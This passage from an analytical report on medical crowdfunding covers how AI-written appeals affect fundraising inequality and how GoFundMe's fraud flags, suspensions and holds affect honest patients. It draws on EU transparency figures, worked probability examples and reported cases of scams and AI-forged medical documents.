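Data from outside crowdfunding suggest that less educated people do use AI for writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders. In highly urban areas, an estimated 21.4% of complaints from less educated places were written with AI assistance by the third quarter of 2024, compared with 17.8% from more educated ones. Poverty does not explain the whole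 pattern, since use was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, both poor states.

AI writing tools may not help everyone equally, even if everyone uses them equally. *Whose ChatGPT?* (2024) analyzed 1.14 million pieces of writing by 16,791 students at an American public university. After ChatGPT appeared, the gap in writing quality between linguistically disadvantaged students and others narrowed, but the improvement was somewhat more concentrated among students from better-off families. GoFundMe has published its coach's results as totals and averages, without a breakdown by organizers' income, education or number of contacts.

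AI-written appeals can narrow the gap between two campaigns in relative terms while widening it in dollars. Suppose that without AI, one patient's campaign would raise $10,000 and another's $1,000. AI improves the second patient's page more, so the first total rises by 5% to $10,500 and the second by 30% to $1,300. The first patient now raises about eight times as much as the second instead of ten times, but the dollar gap has grown from $9,000 to $9,200. It would shrink only if the second patient's percentage gain were more than ten times the first's.

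The coach's advice on sharing probably favors people with networks. It can remind Dana to write to ten more of Ruth's colleagues, but this helps only if Ruth has those colleagues and they can afford to give. The text matters more for a patient with few friends, because strangers know nothing else about the patient, but they have to find the page first. Suppose better writing makes strangers 20% more likely to give and does not affect Ruth's friends, who give $2,000. If 5,000 strangers see her page, their gifts rise from $300 to $360, which adds less than 3% to her total. If the platform displays the page prominently and 50,000 see it, their gifts rise from $3,000 to $3,600, which is ten times the dollar increase and adds 12% to her total.

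Better writing also may not narrow racial gaps, which were no smaller among campaigns with more humanizing details.

Good writing may help a campaign less once everyone can produce it. Before Change.org introduced its AI writing tool, better-written petitions tended to attract more support. Afterwards, writing quality predicted success less well, and on some measures better-written petitions tended to do worse. If the same happens on medical platforms, a good story will no longer help an unknown patient stand out, and donors may rely more on whether they know the organizer. Donors will also be less able to judge from fluent writing whether a campaign is genuine, because AI can write a false appeal as easily as a true one.

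## Fraud detection, suspended campaigns and held money

A stranger who reads Dana's page can't confirm that Ruth has lymphoma. GoFundMe can ask for proof, but it mostly checks campaigns after they go online. A check can therefore interrupt donations to an honest patient as well as stop a false appeal.

### From a flag to a decision

A review usually starts with an automated flag or a report from a user. In its EU transparency report for 2025, GoFundMe says its software looks for prohibited terms, harmful images and "high-risk fundraising behavior", which it does not define. Reports can also come from expert organizations that regulators recognize as "trusted flaggers" under the Digital Services Act. These organizations sent GoFundMe six reports in 2025, and it removed four of the campaigns.

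The software can suspend a campaign automatically, possibly before a reviewer has read it, or a moderator can suspend it by hand. GoFundMe says trained reviewers make every final decision. If the reviewer finds no violation, the campaign comes back online. Otherwise GoFundMe removes it permanently and, in the most serious or repeated cases, also bans the organizer's account.

A hold pauses withdrawals but usually leaves the page online. According to GoFundMe's *Enforcement and Reporting Mechanisms*, the company tries to keep accepting donations during the review, so Dana could keep collecting while Ruth waited for the money. GoFundMe's terms allow a hold when the company needs more information, when it decides that the money should go to someone other than the organizer, when a court orders one, or when the use of the money has materially changed. The last could happen if Ruth's insurer paid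 the bill after all and she wanted to spend the donations on something else.

During a hold, GoFundMe emails the organizer. According to its help page on holds, it might ask how long the organizer has known the beneficiary, whether the money will also cover household bills, and whether the organizer knows most of the donors personally. It may also want photo ID, bank statements, utility bills or receipts. The review typically takes two to five business days once the company has everything it needs, but each answer can lead to new questions.

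Ruth can't answer the email herself. GoFundMe tells beneficiaries to ask the organizer whether a request has arrived, so Ruth's money could be stuck because Dana missed a message. If Dana doesn't provide the evidence, the terms allow GoFundMe to refund the donors.

### How many suspended campaigns come back

GoFundMe publishes these figures for the European Union. The GoFundMe report for 2024 starts on February 17.

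| | 2024 (from February 17) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 6,855 | 12,080 |
| Cleared | 2,534 | 3,807 |
| Campaign removed | 1,045 | 2,428 |
| Organizer banned | 1,649 | 1,949 |
| No outcome listed | 1,627 | 3,896 |
| Cleared, as a share of all suspensions | 37% | 32% |
| Cleared, as a share of those with a listed outcome | 48% | 47% |

Suspensions rose from about 21 a day to 33. In both years, almost half of the suspensions with a listed outcome ended with the campaign back online.

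GoFundMe eventually cleared between 32% and 64% of the 2025 suspensions, depending on how many of the 3,896 with no listed outcome it cleared. The true share may be closer to 32%, because another table in the same report lists 8,183 removals and bans that GoFundMe made on its own initiative, far more than the 4,377 it attributes to suspensions. Some of the suspensions with no listed outcome may have ended in these removals and bans, though GoFundMe may also remove campaigns without suspending them first.

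Only 451 of these 8,183 actions, or 5.5%, came under the rule against fraudulent or misleading campaigns. Another 2,141 involved sanctions on countries, people and organizations, and 1,032 involved raffles and other gambling. The largest group, 3,629, came under a catch-all rule against anything else GoFundMe considers objectionable or harmful, and some of these might have involved suspected fraud.

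GoFundMe received 18,980 reports from EU users in 2025 but took action only 648 times, with a median delay of 14.8 hours. Several people can report the same campaign, so these figures do not show what share of the reported campaigns were honest. Fraud and deceptive practices accounted for 292 of the 648 actions, a much larger share than among the actions GoFundMe started itself.

Organizers formally appealed only seven of the 12,080 suspensions in 2025, or about one in 1,700, and won all seven after a median of 46 hours. These organizers were probably unusually sure of their case, so their success doesn't show that most suspensions were mistakes. The small number of appeals doesn't show that organizers were satisfied either, since GoFundMe cleared thousands of campaigns without an appeal. Six of 26 appeals against removal succeeded, as did 1 of 14 appeals against bans.

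These figures cover every kind of campaign, from funerals to school trips. GoFundMe does not publish how long the suspensions lasted, how much the campaigns missed in donations, or whether medical campaigns or particular groups of organizers were more likely to be suspended.

### Rare fraud and false alarms

In 2021 a GoFundMe spokesperson said fraud affected fewer than one in 1,000 campaigns, according to AARP's *Beware of Phony Fundraisers on GoFundMe*. The company can only count the fraud it knows about, so the real rate may be higher.

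Fraud's share of the money donated may also differ from its share of campaigns. AARP describes people who invented a cancer diagnosis and collected $23,000 in one case and over $30,000 in another. The average campaign in Kenworthy and Igra's data raised $4,600. If false campaigns generally raised five times the average, a fraud rate of one in 1,000 campaigns would cost donors about $5 of every $1,000 they gave. Cases that reach a court probably involve larger sums than most frauds.

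When fraud is this rare, even accurate software will flag mostly honest people. Suppose that one in 1,000 campaigns is fraudulent, and that the software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest campaigns. Out of 100,000 campaigns, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

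The software flags 11 honest campaigns for every fraud it catches. In general,

share of flags that are correct = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × w)

where r is the fraud rate, c is the share of frauds that the software catches, and w is the share of honest campaigns that it wrongly flags. Here the result is 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one honest campaign in 1,100.

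Human review corrects most of these errors. If reviewers judged 95% of the flagged campaigns correctly, they would remove about 86 frauds and 50 honest campaigns. A second review on appeal could reinstate some of the 50, if their organizers knew they could appeal and had the documents.

In this example, 92% of the flagged campaigns are honest, while GoFundMe cleared 47% of the EU suspensions with a listed outcome. These figures aren't comparable because campaigns break one of GoFundMe's 21 rules much more often than they commit fraud, and some violations, such as raffles, are easy to recognize. The software may also send doubtful cases to a moderator without suspending the campaigns. The EU data therefore can't show how accurately GoFundMe detects fraud.

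### What a week offline costs

The cost of a wrong suspension depends on when it happens. Suppose Ruth's campaign would raise $1,000 in its first week and then half as much each week as the week before, for a total of $2,000.

| Week offline | Money due that week | Loss if no donors return | Loss if half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | 50% of the total | 25% |
| Second | $500 | 25% | 12.5% |
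| Fifth | About $62 | 3% | 1.6% |

A suspension in the first week loses the most money because that is when Dana sends out the link. Ruth's colleagues would click on it and find the page unavailable, and some might assume the appeal was false. The campaign would also have no recent donations when it came back, and recent donations are one of the factors that may affect its position in GoFundMe's search results. If early gifts attract later ones, as they did on Kickstarter, the campaign would also raise less in later weeks.

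With a hold in the same week, Ruth would still raise the full $2,000 but receive it later. That is usually a smaller loss, unless a hospital requires a deposit before treating her. A hold also protects donors about as well as a suspension, since nobody can withdraw the money and GoFundMe can refund it. A hold is therefore the better first response to a flag that is probably wrong. A suspension makes more sense when the evidence is strong or the page itself does harm, for example by using a child's photograph without permission.

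A complaint to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), which publishes complaints about American companies and the companies' replies, shows how long people can wait for held money. On August 18, 2024, an organizer complained about a campaign that had raised over $2,400 for a family living under bombardment with several health crises. GoFundMe had asked for information on August 8, and the organizer reported sending all of it the next day. On August 26, GoFundMe apologized and said it had lifted the "precautionary hold", but that the transfer would take another two to five business days.

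GoFundMe had 423 complaints on the site over three years, a small number for a company whose users start thousands of campaigns a day. The complaints are examples of the problem, but they can't show how common it is, because people complain when something goes wrong.

### Who is more likely to face a mistaken flag?

There is no public data on whether mistaken flags affect some patients more than others. GoFundMe's published rules and questions suggest three groups to look at.

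GoFundMe's reviews may mistakenly flag patients with family or helpers abroad. Removals and bans under the sanctions rule rose from 414 in 2024 to 2,141 in 2025, so foreign connections clearly matter in these reviews. But the table lists only campaigns that GoFundMe acted against. It leaves out anyone the company suspected because of a relative's address and later cleared, so it can't show whether the screening makes many mistakes.

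People without standard documents could also have more trouble. An organizer with a passport and a bank account in her own name can answer most of GoFundMe's questions in an afternoon, but someone who has recently moved or who shares a relative's account may not be able to. One person complained to the BBB that a payout had failed because the bank account was mainly in a stepmother's name, and that it still didn't go through after they opened a new account. Matching names helps prevent a thief from redirecting the money, but the rule is harder on people who bank through their families.

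A third possible group is patients who suddenly attract attention. GoFundMe says machine learning helps it detect "abnormalities", while people consider the context. A jump from two gifts a day to 200 in an hour is abnormal, and it might mean either that the campaign was on the evening news or that somebody is testing stolen credit cards. During a hold, GoFundMe asks, among other things, whether the donors are strangers to the organizer.

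Fraud checks could undermine efforts to give campaigns more equal exposure. A ranking rule that moved up patients with few friends would bring them many donations from strangers at once, a pattern that might trigger a review. The platform could take its own promotion into account, but only if the ranking team tells the fraud team which campaigns it has promoted.

GoFundMe could use its own records to test for unequal treatment by comparing how often it clears suspended campaigns in different groups. If it cleared 60% of suspended campaigns with foreign donors and 30% of the rest, its software would probably be suspending the first group on weaker evidence. Reviewers can also be biased, so people who can't see where the donors live would need to recheck a sample from both groups.

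### Why strict checks can help honest patients

A campaign that attracts wide attention can mislead thousands of donors before anyone notices. In September 2026, GoFundMe took down an appeal for an 81-year-old man whose wife had cancer. The organizer had presented herself as a neighbor but was the couple's daughter, according to TMZ's *GoFundMe Pulls Campaign to Raise Money for Woman's Cancer Treatments* (2026). She said she thought the story would have more impact if it came from someone outside the family. GoFundMe received a tip on September 25 and, within three days, had investigated and refunded everyone. The refunds totaled more than $745,000, according to Marocco's *$745K returned to donors* (2026).

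GoFundMe handled a similar deception more leniently in 2021. AARP describes a woman near Las Vegas who asked for rent money for herself and her three daughters, then admitted that she was not their biological mother and that her partner was their father. GoFundMe held the money, made her post a correction and offered donors refunds. The total fell from $234,000 to $184,000 in four days, so most of the money stayed with the family. Many donors apparently cared more about the children's need than about who their mother was. GoFundMe did not give donors that choice in the cancer case. If the wife was as ill as the page said, she lost far more money than almost any honest campaign raises.

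The argument for being strict is that donors who hear about such cases may stop giving to other patients. In China, widespread public skepticism about the platforms seems to have made patients and their families more distrustful too, according to Li, Huang and colleagues in *Trust-Building Strategies of Fundraising Consultants in Chinese Medical Crowdfunding Platforms*.

The size of this effect determines whether strict checks are worth their cost. Suppose the 100,000 campaigns in the earlier example raise an average of $4,600, for a total of $460 million, and GoFundMe suspends the 999 wrongly flagged ones during their first week. If each loses half of its donations, the loss is $2.3 million, or 0.5% of the total. Strict checks would then increase the total that honest patients receive if they kept giving from falling by more than 0.5%. A fall that large seems quite possible after a well-publicized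 fraud, though it would be hard to measure.

A 0.5% fall in giving is spread across many campaigns and costs the average one $23, while a wrong suspension costs each of the 999 patients $2,300. Strict checks could therefore raise the total and still be unfair to patients whose campaigns are wrongly suspended. Holds and faster reviews would reduce these patients' losses without letting suspected frauds withdraw the money.

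### When the illness is real

Checking a diagnosis does not stop someone from stealing money raised for a patient who really is ill. BBC News' *Children with cancer scammed out of millions fundraised for their treatment* (2025) found 15 families who said they had received little or nothing from campaigns in their children's names. Nine of the families had campaigns that seemed to come from one network, and they had received none of the roughly $4 million those campaigns appeared to have raised.

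One was the family of Khalil, a seven-year-old in the Philippines. His mother said a film crew attached him to a fake drip and put chopped onions beside him to make him cry. She received a $700 filming fee and later heard that the video had failed, but the campaign page showed $27,000 raised. Khalil died a year after the filming. A former recruiter told the BBC that the network wanted "beautiful children" aged three to nine, with white skin and no hair. The organizers chose patients they expected donors to respond to, much as a ranking rule that maximizes donations would.

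A second investigation, The Kyiv Independent's *Sick Ukrainian children exploited in fraudulent charity campaigns linked to US, Israel*, traced a network of nonprofits and found that less than 1% of the money appeared to reach the children.

Real medical records would have supported these appeals, so a platform would have had to check where the money went. GoFundMe's rule that Ruth enters her own bank details gives some protection, but it would not help a family that didn't know the campaign existed unless the platform contacted them before releasing any money.

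### AI-made patients and documents

AI makes it easier to invent a patient and fake the proof of illness. King of Computer Media's *A Chinese beggar used an AI-generated photo of a critically ill girl* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a person in China begged for money with such a picture but had forgotten to remove the watermark of Doubao, a Chinese AI app. Later that year, videos of a father crying beside his unconscious daughter spread widely. Many were AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (2026), though viewers were asked for prayers, not money.

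Forged documents are a bigger problem for platforms because reviewers rely on documents to check campaigns. A man in Shanghai used AI to change the name, dates and amounts in pictures of another patient's medical records, then demanded compensation from restaurants for food poisoning. Two of them paid him a total of 2,500 yuan, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026). Police noticed blurred stamps, inconsistent printing and an oddly detailed cause of illness, and the hospital confirmed that it had no record of him, according to Huanqiu's *上海一男子假装“吃坏肚子”并用AI伪造证明* (2026). This wasn't a crowdfunding case, but the same kind of forgery could support a medical campaign.

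A hospital also exposed a recent case in India. A man on X appealed for money for a 12-year-old girl's eye surgery and reportedly raised over 150,000 rupees. Shroff Eye Centre then warned that documents with its letterhead were allegedly fake (Kharade, *Jay Singh Rathore Scam*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Man who posed as Jay Singh Rathore sent to judicial custody* (2026) reports that the man had posed as the girl's 16-year-old brother and that a court sent him to judicial custody. Neither report mentions AI. Donors used payment details he had posted on X, so the appeal apparently never went through a crowdfunding platform's checks.

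These cases show that AI forgery is possible and sometimes works, but not how often it happens on medical crowdfunding sites. If AI forgery raised the fraud rate to five in 1,000, the same software would catch 450 frauds per 100,000 campaigns, miss 50 instead of 10, and flag 995 honest campaigns. A larger share of flagged campaigns, 31%, would be fraudulent, but reviewers would have to judge more convincing documents.

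AI-written text is a poor warning sign of fraud because so many honest organizers use AI. On GoFundMe, 80% of titles are AI-assisted. If the same share of honest campaigns had AI-assisted writing, software that treated it as suspicious would flag almost 80,000 honest campaigns out of every 100,000 campaigns. Confirmation from a hospital is much stronger evidence, but it takes staff time and needs the patient's consent, so a platform might reserve it for campaigns that have raised a lot of money or that it is about to promote.

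Reviewing cases before organizers share them, as Waterdrop's platform does, can prevent some sudden suspensions, but it delays every campaign. Checking 100,000 campaigns for two days each adds up to 200,000 days of waiting, compared with about 7,000 days if 999 honest campaigns are suspended for a week. A day of waiting before launch probably does much less harm than a day of suspension, since friends who haven't yet received the link can still give when it arrives. But two days may be too long for a patient who needs to pay a hospital tomorrow.
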